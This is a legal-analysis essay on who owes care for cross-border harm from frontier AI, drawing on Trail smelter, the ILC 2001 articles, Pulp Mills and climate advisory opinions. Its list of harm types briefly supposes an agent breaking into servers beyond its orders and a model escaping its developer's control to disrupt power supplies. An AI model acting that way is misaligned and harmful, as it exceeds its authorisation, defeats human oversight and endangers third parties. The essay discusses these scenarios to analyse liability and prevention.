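# Standards of care for frontier AI whose effects cross borders

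## What a standard of care is and who owes it

A standard of care is the level of care that a person, a company or a state must take to avoid harming others. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A model trained in one country can harm people, firms and governments in many others. Lawyers call it transboundary harm when an activity in one state harms people in another.

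Two parties at the source of the risk may owe care: the developer and the state of origin. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release and use it. The state of origin is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. They owe care to different claimants under different bodies of law, and public argument about AI tends to confuse the two.

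### From duty to remedy

Suppose a man burns garden waste beside his fence on a windy afternoon, and sparks set fire to the neighbour's shed and burn it down. She can make him pay only if she establishes each of these points. The man owed a duty of care to people within reach of his fire. The duty required him to meet a standard, roughly what a sensible person does with a bonfire, such as waiting for a calm day, building it away from the fence and keeping a hose ready. He breached the duty by doing none of this. His breach caused the loss; if lightning had already burnt the shed down, he would owe her nothing. The remedy is money for a new shed.

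The first two links, the duty of care and the standard of care, are easy to confuse. The international lawyer Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, points out that people who speak of a "duty of care" often mean the standard. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since abandoned, even defined "duty of care" as "a required standard of conduct" (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The distinction matters because nobody owes a general duty to avoid harming anyone at any time, as Besson observes, so a claimant must first point to a right or interest that the law protects. A developer can be very careless and still owe nothing to a person whose kind of injury falls outside any duty.

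The neighbour's claim is one of negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The main alternative is strict liability, where the person who caused the harm pays whether or not he took care. *Standards of Liability*, a book chapter on environmental harm, explains that negligence requires both a breach of the standard and a causal link, while strict liability requires only the causal link. Under strict liability the hose and the calm day would be irrelevant, though a few defences may survive, such as an act of war or the victim's own negligence. The moral case for requiring fault is that a person should bear someone else's loss only if he has done something wrong. Its weakness is that if the man was careful and the shed burnt anyway, the neighbour bears a loss that was not her fault either. Legislators and treaty-makers have often chosen strict liability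 for activities with unusually high risks, such as nuclear power.

### The developer's duty and the state's duty

Now suppose the fence is an international border. The neighbour can still sue the man under national law if a court will hear her case. Her government may also complain to his government that it let people light fires along the border without any rules. This is a separate claim, against his state rather than the man, and it falls under international law. Her country is the affected state, meaning the one where people suffer the harm or are likely to.

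*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) deals with this second relation. It is a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law. The Commission remarks in a note to its commentary that standards of liability, burdens of proof and remedies differ between state responsibility and operator liability. Under the articles, states likely to be affected take part in managing the risk but cannot veto the activity. A state's failure to take preventive measures does not make the activity itself unlawful.

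By this reasoning, a government that never supervised an AI developer might breach its duty to another state even if the developer's release broke no rule. A developer might also lose a negligence case abroad even if its home government had done everything one could expect of it.

International law generally does not treat harm caused by a country's AI company as harm caused by the country. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it, meaning that it legally counts as the state's own act, and also breaches one of the state's international obligations. The conduct of a ministry or an army is attributable to the state, but the conduct of a private person or company normally is not, unless that person or company was in fact acting on the state's instructions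 or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice considered how much control makes a group's acts attributable to a state in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). Bosnia and Herzegovina claimed that Serbia was responsible for genocide. The Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia's government had supported that army with money for several years and had paid some of its officers, but the Court declined to attribute the massacres to Serbia. The army was not an organ of the Serbian state and did not depend on it completely, and Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's government gave instructions for the massacres or had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. A subsidy or a government contract is therefore unlikely to be enough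 to make an AI developer's acts attributable to its state.

Serbia lost on a different point, its own failure to try to prevent the genocide. The Genocide Convention required it to try, whoever the killers were. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders than any other state bound by the Convention, it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and it could not show that it had taken any initiative to avert the killing.

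Besson gives this as one reason why lawyers now turn so often to due diligence, the standard of care that states must meet under international law in preventing harm. A claimant who relies on it does not have to prove attribution. She must show instead that the state foresaw or should have foreseen the harm, that the source lay within its territory, jurisdiction or control, that the state was able to act, and that it did not take reasonable measures. Besson also notes that private companies themselves have very few obligations under international law to prevent such harm. The developer's own duty therefore comes mainly from national law (and, in Europe, EU law).

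### Effort and outcome

Serbia broke an obligation of conduct, a duty to make adequate efforts, which a state can meet even if the harm occurs. According to the International Court of Justice, states had to "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent genocide. If genocide took place, a state was responsible if it had manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have contributed to preventing it. The word "might" makes a claim much easier to prove, since the claimant need not show that the measures would have worked.

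An obligation of result is a duty to bring about an outcome, and it is breached if that outcome does not occur. If the obligation were that no spark may cross the border fence, a single spark crossing would be a breach. Due diligence is usually associated with obligations of conduct, and the effort it requires depends on factors such as the gravity of the risk and the state's means.

Care is no excuse under either an obligation of result or strict liability, but the two differ in whether the party that pays has necessarily done wrong. A state that misses a required result has done wrong, and it must stop the breach and make reparation. A person who is strictly liable pays because the activity was his, and may have done nothing wrong. For that reason the International Law Commission left compensation for lawful conduct outside its articles on responsibility.

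The Srebrenica judgment is only a limited guide for frontier AI. The Court was applying one treaty, and Besson notes that it refused to lay down a general case law on duties to prevent. Supervising a chatbot company badly is also very different from Belgrade's conduct in 1995. But the order of the Court's questions still applies. It asked first whether the act was the state's own and, if not, whether the state had a duty to prevent it and did too little.

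### Four kinds of cross-border effect

Frontier AI can do harm across borders in at least four ways.

- Misuse by third parties: a criminal gang uses a foreign company's model to write the software that shuts down a hospital.
- Unauthorised acts by agents: an agent with orders to test one firm's network breaks into another firm's servers abroad.
- Harm to individuals through content: a user has a model make a fake sexual image of a woman who lives on another continent from the developer.
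- Systemic or catastrophic harm: a model slips out of its developer's control and disrupts power supplies in several countries.

The kinds overlap. If someone uses a stolen model to help build a biological weapon, the case belongs to the first kind and, if the weapon works, also to the last. The kinds are still worth separating because the legal difficulty arises at a different point in each.

In misuse cases, the difficulty tends to be causation, since another person's deliberate act stands between the developer and the victim. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should answer for harm that others do with their systems, just as the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for what intruders do if it failed to secure the plant. The analogy works well for a stolen model but is weaker for ordinary misuse, where the wrongdoer is a customer and the company cannot stay in business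 if it keeps customers out. In those cases, care has to mean something like refusing certain requests and watching for abuse.

When an AI agent acts on its own, there may be no human wrongdoer to blame. The dispute is then about the standard of care, including what access the developer should have given the agent, how closely the developer should have monitored it, and whether this sort of behaviour should have been expected. With a fake image, the chain of causation is usually short, and the harder question is what duty was owed, because countries protect dignity, privacy and reputation to different degrees. After a catastrophe, the remedy may be inadequate because the loss could exceed anything the developer or its insurers can pay. Money would also often not restore what people had lost, which is the International Law Commission's reason for preferring prevention to compensation.

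### Why care is hard to specify

Developers only partly know what a new model can do before they release it. They train it on a general task and then test it to discover its capabilities, but tests miss things. Developers may still be responsible for some of what they failed to find. Where legal responsibility depends on what someone ought to have foreseen, a party that did not look cannot plead ignorance. The standard of care for a model therefore largely concerns how thoroughly its developer must investigate what it can do.

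The search for risks has no obvious limit, though, because the model has no single use. Governments suggested a list of hazardous activities, but the International Law Commission decided against one. It thought that changes in technology would soon make the list outdated, and that an activity's risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how it is carried out. A general-purpose model has thousands of applications, and the developer does not choose most of them.

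A model can also cause harm before its public release. Kierans and colleagues describe companies that may run their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with broad permissions and without regulators being able to see them. Deployment therefore has to cover any way of putting a model to use: public release, release to selected users, and use inside the company, including tests connected to outside systems. An outsider hurt in such a test may not even know that it took place, let alone have the records that would show carelessness.

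Another difficulty is that a developer can open a model to users in most of the world on its first day. Almost every state could then be affected, whereas a factory has few neighbours and its owner can name them. Such a release also leaves no period of local use in which to learn from small accidents.

What a developer can do after releasing a model depends on how it was released. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can correct or withdraw it, and the standard of care can include how quickly it does so. Kierans and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where they find that developers have a duty to keep monitoring and patching their products. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have copied them and the developer can't recall the copies, so all the care has to come before release.

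Last, industry practice changes fast. Courts often judge care by what others in the trade do, but they can require more. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugs commonly went without one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. Frontier AI is developed by a handful of companies whose methods change from one model to the next. By the time a case comes to trial, the judge may have to work out what a careful developer would have done several models earlier. *Standards of Liability* discusses the legal scholar L. F. E. Goldie, who saw a similar difficulty in nuclear power and space flight and argued for strict liability there partly for that reason.

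### The questions to put to each case

Any case of cross-border harm, old or new, can be taken apart with the same five questions.

1. Who owes care: the developer, the state of origin, or both?
2. To whom do they owe it, and for which kinds of harm?
3. How much care must they take, and what raises or lowers the amount?
4. By what evidence does anyone judge whether they took it, and who holds that evidence?
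5. Who can enforce the duty: the injured person, a regulator, or another state?

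## The Trail smelter and the rules on hazardous activities

In the 1930s, three arbitrators had to decide what Canada owed the United States for damage caused by smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border. They could find no earlier international decision on air pollution. According to the award (United Nations, *Trail smelter case*, 1941), the smelter's owner built two 409-foot stacks in the mid-1920s and greatly increased output. By 1930 the smelter was emitting 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and trees.

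A farmer south of the border made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage and paid several landowners. These private settlements stopped after residents formed an association in 1928 whose members could not settle individually. By then the US government had taken up the matter. A joint commission of the two countries valued the damage done before 1932 at $350,000, which Canada agreed to pay. The damage continued, so in 1935 the governments agreed by treaty to have a tribunal of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman decide the remaining issues.

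In 1938 the arbitrators awarded a further $78,000 for damage to land and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. Once the United States had proved that the fumes had done damage, the arbitrators accepted a reasonable estimate of the amount. But they awarded nothing for local businesses that had lost trade because their customers had become poorer, a loss they called "too indirect and remote". A claim by a shop that lost customers because an AI-assisted attack closed the local factory would probably fail for the same reason.

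The final award, in 1941, held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Later lawyers took this rule from the case. The arbitrators borrowed both conditions from disputes between American states in the US Supreme Court. In one of these, Missouri complained that Illinois was polluting a shared river system, and lost partly because it was doing the same.

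The case is less helpful on how careful a state must be. The arbitrators never asked whether Canada had supervised the smelter properly, because the treaty already recorded Canada's acceptance of responsibility for the damage. Their ruling on future damage was closer to strict liability than to a duty of effort. Once the two governments had arranged how to handle claims, compensation would be due for any further damage, even if the smelter followed every rule the arbitrators had set.

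The award set out in detail what the smelter had to do. For three years the arbitrators' scientific advisers studied the valley's air with balloons, aeroplanes and sulphur recorders on both sides of the border. They found that the worst fumes came down at about nine or ten on summer mornings, when the sun disturbed the gas that had collected overhead. The tribunal then set hourly sulphur limits that varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. Rain or snow lowered the limit by two tons an hour. If the recorder nearest the smelter showed too much gas while the wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour or, in still air, stop them. It also had to go below the limits whenever prudent operation required it.

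Both governments received monthly summaries of the smelter's operation, and their investigators could inspect the plant at any reasonable time. Either government could ask a panel of scientists to change the rules. The tribunal rejected an American proposal for a fixed payment whenever sulfur dioxide passed a certain concentration, because it thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

This kind of hour-by-hour control would suit a model that runs on its developer's own servers. But the limits at Trail depended on three years of measuring one pollutant at one plant, and the developer of a new model has no comparable data.

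### The 2001 articles, step by step

The arbitrators' rule applied to fumes. Sixty years later, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) extended the idea to any lawful activity that carries a risk of significant transboundary harm "through [its] physical consequences" (article 1). The articles cover harm to people, property or the environment.

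"Significant" is a lower threshold than the one in Trail. The Commission explains that the harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something like health, industry or property. States have to tolerate lesser harm from each other.

Article 2 defines risk by combining the probability of an accident with its size. It includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, regardless of what the operator believed. An activity can also become risky later, and the Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous.

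Under article 3 the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or at least to minimise the risk. This includes finding out which activities on its territory are risky. Article 4 requires the states concerned to cooperate in good faith, and article 5 requires laws and monitoring. Where a private company runs the activity, the state must set up suitable regulation and apply it, but does not have to involve itself in the company's operations.

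Article 6 requires an operator to get the state's authorisation before starting a risky activity, making a major change to one, or changing a harmless activity into a risky one. Existing risky activities need authorisation too. If the operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and if necessary withdraw its authorisation. Under article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad, including any environmental impact assessment, which is a study of a project's likely effects before it starts.

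Articles 8 to 17 bring in the other states. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. Any of the states can then ask for consultations, in which they must look for a fair balance of interests. Article 10 lists what they should weigh:

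- how great the risk is, and what means exist to prevent, reduce or repair the harm;
- how much the activity benefits the state of origin, compared with the possible harm to the other state;
- the risk to the environment, and the chances of restoring it;
- how far each state is willing to share the cost of prevention;
- whether the activity would still be viable after paying for prevention, and whether the operator could carry it on elsewhere, in another way, or replace it with something else;
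- the standards that the affected state applies to similar activities at home, and those in comparable regional or international practice.

Some governments wondered whether bargaining of this kind would weaken the duty of due diligence. The special rapporteur, the member of the International Law Commission in charge of the drafting, told the Commission that it would not. He thought the bargaining merely defined the duty in a way that both sides could accept.

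If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account. A state that has received no notice can ask for it, giving its reasons. While the activity continues, the states must exchange information and warn the public at risk of the dangers. The state of origin may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but it must share as much as it can.

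Article 15 forbids discrimination, so the state of origin must give foreigners at risk access to its courts and other procedures on the same terms as its own people. The state must also prepare emergency plans and, if an emergency occurs, notify the affected states without delay.

### What makes a state diligent

Article 3 imposes an obligation of conduct, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The International Law Commission describes the required care as that "expected of a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor activities in its territory. The care must be proportionate to the hazard. How much is required depends on the operation's size, location and materials, with internationally accepted standards as a reference point.

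A government can't defend itself by showing that it treated foreigners no worse than its own citizens. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this definition overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. A state that said its statutes gave it no power to stop the release of an AI system would be making much the same argument as Britain.

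The Commission also expects governments to keep up with technology, since a procedure that is adequate today may not be later. It accepts precautions against serious or irreversible damage even where the science is uncertain. Poorer states may do less, but every state must do at least some monitoring of hazardous activities.

How much a government should be expected to know about a company on its territory was contentious during the drafting. Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao, the special rapporteur who saw the articles through to adoption, recounts the dispute in a note for the United Nations, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). His predecessor, Julio Barboza, had wanted to presume that a state knew of the risks unless there was evidence to the contrary. Developing countries objected. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, in India, at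 a chemical plant that an American company controlled. The final version requires that the state knew, or should have known, of the risk. The same difficulty would arise for a country that hosts a foreign developer's data centre and knows little about what runs there.

After a 1986 accident at the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

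### Pulp Mills: bad procedure, no proven pollution

Argentina tested these ideas in court after Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border between them. Both sites were near the town of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú (Maljean-Dubois and Richard, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The Spanish sponsors of one mill abandoned it in 2006. The other, Orion, is one of the largest pulp mills in the world. It began operating in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

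A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay set up a joint river commission and required each country to inform it before going ahead with works such as pulp mills. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had issued its initial environmental permits without informing the commission and had failed to notify Argentina of the plans through it. The Court therefore held that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. But it held that authorising the Orion mill had not breached Uruguay's substantive obligations to protect the river.

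Argentina lost the substantive claim on the evidence. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the Court's finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had acted without the required diligence. Argentina won on procedure, but as Pemmaraju reports, the Court considered a declaration that Uruguay had broken the rules a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open. The Court also confirmed that a duty to negotiate does not give the other state a veto.

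The International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in pulp mills dispute* notes that Uruguay should have sent its impact assessment to Argentina before granting any environmental authorisation. Under the judgment, each state decides what its assessment must contain, taking into account the nature and size of the project and its likely effects. A state could therefore satisfy the rule with a rather thin study, though it must exercise due diligence in carrying out the assessment.

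Uruguay broke a river treaty that required it to inform the river commission, and no such treaty exists for AI. But the duty to assess has a wider basis. Payne reads the judgment as recognising environmental impact assessment as a duty under international law. The Court applied that duty again in 2015, in two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over works on and beside the San Juan River. According to Pemmaraju's summary, neither country proved that the other's works had caused significant transboundary harm, but Costa Rica was in breach because it had started building a road along the river without an assessment. Nicaragua did not need an assessment for its dredging, which posed no risk of significant harm.

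An injured state can therefore prove a missing assessment or notice much more easily than inadequate supervision, because it only has to show that the document doesn't exist. Judging whether a government supervised a company well enough requires technical evidence, which is mostly held by the government and the company.

### A model with downloadable weights

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model next month, so that anyone can download and run it. In the developer's tests, the model appears to be good at finding and exploiting faults in the control software of water plants. There is also a remote chance that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developer's home state has agreed to follow the 2001 articles, and we assume for now that the harm would count as physical.

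The release is lawful and takes place on the state's territory. The risk to water plants falls within the definition if harm is likely, as it may be, since many people will download the model and some plants abroad run old software. The pathogen risk also qualifies because the harm, though improbable, would be disastrous. If the only danger were that the model gave some foreign users bad recipes, the articles would not apply.

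By this point the state should already have a law requiring developers to report such models, and an office with staff who can test them (articles 3 and 5). If its officials first hear of the model on the day it is released, the state has probably fallen short before anyone is hurt. A rich country with an AI industry could hardly claim to lack experts.

The developer then needs permission (article 6), even if it has been running the same model harmlessly on its own servers, because publishing the weights may turn a harmless activity into a risky one. This step matters most because the state cannot undo the release by withdrawing its permission later.

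Before deciding, the state must have an assessment of the possible harm abroad (article 7). A useful assessment would have to include tests of the model with its safeguards removed, since people who hold the weights can retrain the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. It would also have to consider the water plants of other countries, which may be in worse condition than those at home. Under *Pulp Mills*, the state could choose the tests itself and might rely largely on the developer's own, provided it checked them with some care.

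The assessment shows a significant risk, so the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies (article 8). It may withhold the developer's trade secrets (article 14), and it would have good reason to withhold a list of unrepaired faults in other people's water plants. The developer would certainly object to the wait, because six months is a long delay for a frontier model.

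In the consultations (articles 9 and 10), the affected countries might ask for time to repair their control systems, or ask the developer to offer the model only through its own servers, as another way of carrying on the same activity. The home state could point to the benefits of open release for its researchers and small firms, and ask what the complaining countries allow their own developers to publish. A country that permits similar releases would be in much the same position as Missouri. If the countries could not agree, the home state could still authorise the release after taking the objections into account.

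Once the model is out, the states must keep exchanging information about it (article 12). A foreign water company that suffers an attack must be able to use the home state's courts on the same terms as a domestic one (article 15), but equal access helps little if domestic victims have no good claim either. If criminals start using the model to shut down pumps, the home state must warn the other states at once and tell them what it knows (article 17). Such warnings remain useful after the weights have spread, because plant owners can still repair the faults.

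If the state did all this and somebody contaminated a city's water anyway, the state would have met its obligation. The Commission took up the separate question of who should then bear the loss in its 2006 principles on allocating loss.

### How well the articles fit AI

The assumption about physical harm needs defending. The International Law Commission limited the articles to physical consequences to exclude harm from monetary and economic policy. Under its strict reading of that limit, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. The Commission gives the example of a stockpile of weapons, which can be a hazardous activity because the explosives might go off by accident. The later use of the weapons in a war doesn't count as a consequence of storing them. Published weights fit this reading badly, because they can't explode and other states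 mainly fear that somebody will use them.

One reply is that contaminated water injures people physically, whatever caused it. This meets the definition of harm, but not the Commission's requirement of a physical link between the activity and the harm. A better reply is to rely on the principles behind the articles rather than their literal text. Pemmaraju suggests that parts of the standard of care may apply to cyberattacks, and cites the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who argues that due diligence in environmental law can be adapted to the digital age. States also have an older duty, which the International Court of Justice stated in its *Corfu Channel* judgment, not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That duty has no physical test. On this view, the articles are a guide to what a careful state would do about AI, but an injured state could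 not simply rely on article 1.

The articles also seem designed for activities that threaten a few known neighbours, whereas a downloadable model could affect states anywhere. The definitions partly address this, since they cover harm between states that share no border and allow that more than one state may be likely to be affected. A state that fears for its water plants can also ask for notice under article 11, so the state of origin does not have to identify on its own every state that might be at risk.

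The main difficulty is that no government can hold separate consultations with almost two hundred others about each release. Article 4 tells states to seek help from competent international organisations where necessary, so one body could receive the assessment, pass it on and collect the replies, though somebody would first have to give it that job for AI. Affected states would also take part less directly, and the Commission wanted them involved because they may know their own weak points best.

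The articles may not bind anyone. The International Law Commission drafted them as a framework treaty, but the UN General Assembly only took note of them, and the Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju replies that courts have since confirmed their main components (due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to cooperate) as customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. He is defending his own work, but the judgments on the two rivers support him on assessment and, within the terms of a treaty, on notification. They do not show that custom requires states to wait six months or consider every factor in article 10. A claimant would do better to rely on the general duties and use the detailed articles as evidence of what those duties involve.

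Even when a rule is binding, an injured country needs a court that can hear its claim. The arbitrators could decide the Trail dispute because Canada had agreed to arbitration, and Argentina could sue because the river treaty gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. A country injured by a downloaded model would need a similar agreement with the developer's home state. The articles would not provide one. They let any state in an unsettled dispute insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, but the states only have to consider its findings in good faith.

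## Seabed mining and climate change: a standard that rises with the risk

Under the 2001 articles on prevention, a state must match its care to the hazard, but the articles give little guidance on how much care a particular hazard requires. Three advisory opinions, from 2011, 2024 and 2025, have made this clearer. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an international body. It is not binding, but lawyers treat it as strong evidence of what the law is.

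### What a state owes when it sponsors a miner

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and a private company can mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru and Tonga each sponsored a company, then asked the Authority to defer the applications (American Society of International Law, 2011). In March 2010 Nauru asked the Authority to seek an opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Authority asked the Chamber three questions about what a sponsor must do and what it must pay for.

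The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the sponsoring state responsible for "ensuring" that its company follows the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct (paragraph 110). It reasoned that holding a state liable for every violation by a company under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, but that excusing the state merely because the acts were the company's would also be unsatisfactory (paragraph 112).

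The Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept" that changes with scientific and technical knowledge and with the risk (paragraph 117). Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than extracting the ore, so the state must take more care at each stage. Different minerals may also need different levels of care.

The Authority's own rules became stricter over time. Its regulations on polymetallic nodules, one kind of deposit, mentioned only the best technology available to the company. Its later regulations on sulphides required "best environmental practices", and the Chamber thought the older rules should be interpreted in light of the newer ones (paragraphs 136 and 137). A sponsor could therefore fall below the standard without changing what it did. The same could happen to a government that approved an AI model under last year's testing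 rules and never reviewed it again.

A sponsoring state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in force, and the Chamber did not accept a contract with the company as a substitute (paragraphs 218 to 225). It reasoned that outsiders could not rely on such a contract and might never see it. The convention's text requires legislation, so the requirement does not automatically extend to AI. But the Chamber's reasons apply equally to a government that relies on private agreements with its developers.

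The state also has duties of its own, separate from supervising the company (paragraph 122). It must:

- help the Authority to control the mining;
- apply a precautionary approach;
- apply best environmental practices;
- make sure that there are guarantees in case the Authority issues an emergency order;
- make sure that people harmed by pollution can claim compensation;
- conduct environmental impact assessments.

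A state that neglects one of these cannot escape liability by showing that it supervised the company properly (paragraph 207).

### Sponsors of convenience and unpaid losses

The Chamber considered whether developing states should face less demanding rules as sponsors. It concluded that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to all sponsoring states (paragraph 158). It feared that companies from rich countries might otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to enjoy lighter regulation, spreading sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159). The phrase recalls shipowners who register their vessels in countries with lax rules.

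The Chamber did allow for some differences between states. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states should apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", so this duty may be stricter for developed states (paragraph 161). But the Chamber added that the relevant capabilities are the state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the field concerned (paragraph 162). By that test, a middle-income country with a strong AI industry could not use its income to justify a lower standard.

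The rules can leave victims without full compensation. The company must pay for damage from its wrongful acts. The sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duty and a claimant proves that this failure caused the damage (paragraph 184). The Chamber rejected both strict liability for sponsors (paragraph 189) and residual liability, under which the state would pay whatever the company could not (paragraph 204). If a company causes a disaster and then goes bankrupt, the victims bear the rest of the loss when the state was careful, or when it was careless but nobody can connect its carelessness to the damage. The Chamber suggested that the Authority might set up a trust fund for such cases (paragraph 205), but no comparable authority exists for AI.

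### The 2024 opinion: a stringent standard

On 21 May 2024, the full tribunal issued a unanimous advisory opinion on greenhouse gases, which a commission of small island states had requested (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). The opinion concerns all 169 parties to the Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to the legal forum Just Security, a state can comply with the Paris Agreement and still fall short of its duties under the convention.

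In *Doing the utmost* (Columbia Law School, 2025), the legal scholar Christina Voigt compares the climate opinions. She reports that the tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because emissions create a high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea (paragraph 243). The standard is stricter still where pollution affects the environment of other states (paragraphs 248, 256 and 258). What a state must do does not depend largely on its own discretion (paragraph 257). The tribunal listed scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the risk of harm and the urgency as relevant factors (paragraph 239).

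The tribunal also said that a state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources must do more than one that is less well placed (paragraph 241). A small island state and a large industrial one therefore have the same duty, but different measures will satisfy it.

The tribunal addressed only what states must do, not the consequences of a breach (paragraph 148), as EJIL: Talk!'s *Stringent Due Diligence, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about both.

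### The 2025 opinion: the elements of diligence

In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that the customary duty to prevent harm applies to the climate (paragraph 134). It disagreed with participants who had argued that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, and not a worldwide process with countless sources (paragraph 133). The Court's reasoning would help a country harmed by a downloadable model, whose effects can appear anywhere, although the Court was speaking only of the environment.

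The Court first considered the degree of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its seriousness. It held that the higher these are, the more demanding the standard becomes (paragraph 275). It then set out seven elements for judging whether a state has been diligent.

- Appropriate measures: the state needs a national system of laws, procedures and enforcement that works in practice and covers both public and private operators (paragraphs 281 and 282).
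- Scientific and technological information: the state must actively look for evidence about the harm. If technology to deal with the risk is readily available, the state should use it, though cost matters (paragraphs 283 to 286).
- International rules and standards: these include treaties and custom, but also non-binding norms and recommended technical practices (paragraphs 287 to 289).
- Different capabilities: more capable states must do more, and the requirements grow as a state develops (paragraphs 290 to 292).
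- Precaution: scientific uncertainty is no reason to refrain from preventive action or delay it (paragraphs 293 and 294).
- Risk assessment: a state may use general procedures for many similar activities, but should still assess particularly significant ones individually (paragraphs 295 to 298).
- Notification and consultation: the state must consult others in good faith where this is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm (paragraph 299).

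Anyone applying these elements must do so objectively (paragraph 300), so a government can fail to meet the standard even if it sincerely believes it did enough. For climate change, the Court agreed with the tribunal that the standard is stringent (paragraph 138).

### Private companies and many contributors

Some participants also argued that private companies' emissions are not acts of the state. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, so the emissions don't need to be attributed to the state (paragraph 428). A state may be responsible if, for example, it passed no laws limiting emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. The failure can also involve the licences and subsidies it gives to fossil fuel producers (paragraph 427).

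By the same reasoning, a government that subsidised an AI developer's data centres but never regulated its models could be responsible for failing to regulate them, even though the subsidy alone would not make the developer's acts attributable to the government.

Causation was the harder problem, since every country emits greenhouse gases and no flood comes from one country's emissions alone. The Court first said that a state can breach its duty even if no damage follows, and that a claimant has to prove causation only to obtain reparation (paragraph 433). The seabed rules are narrower because they make a sponsor liable only if there is damage.

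For climate change, the Court kept its usual test of causation, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury (paragraph 436). It did not accept some participants' view that causation is impossible to prove for climate change, or others' view that it should be presumed (paragraph 435). The Court applied the test in two steps (paragraph 437). A claimant must first show that human-caused climate change led to the event, which scientists can often establish. The claimant must then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state or group of states, which depends on the evidence in each case.

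An injured state can claim against one responsible state without suing all the others, and a court can divide responsibility among several states (paragraphs 430 and 431). The Court also noted that scientists can work out each state's total contribution to global emissions (paragraph 429).

Suppose criminals shut down a water plant with the help of models from two countries. The first question would be whether the models made any difference, since the criminals might have found the fault they exploited without them. If the models did make a difference, the claimant would have to show what each home state failed to do and how that contributed to the attack. No inventory records each country's share of AI-assisted attacks. But there are only a few frontier developers, and if a model ran on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to tell from its logs who used the model and for what.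 A model running on the criminals' own computers may leave no such record.

### One minimum or different duties

The 2011 opinion favours a common standard for all sponsors. The climate opinions give more weight to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities. Under it, every state has duties, but they depend on its means, its circumstances, and its past and current emissions (paragraph 148 of the 2025 opinion).

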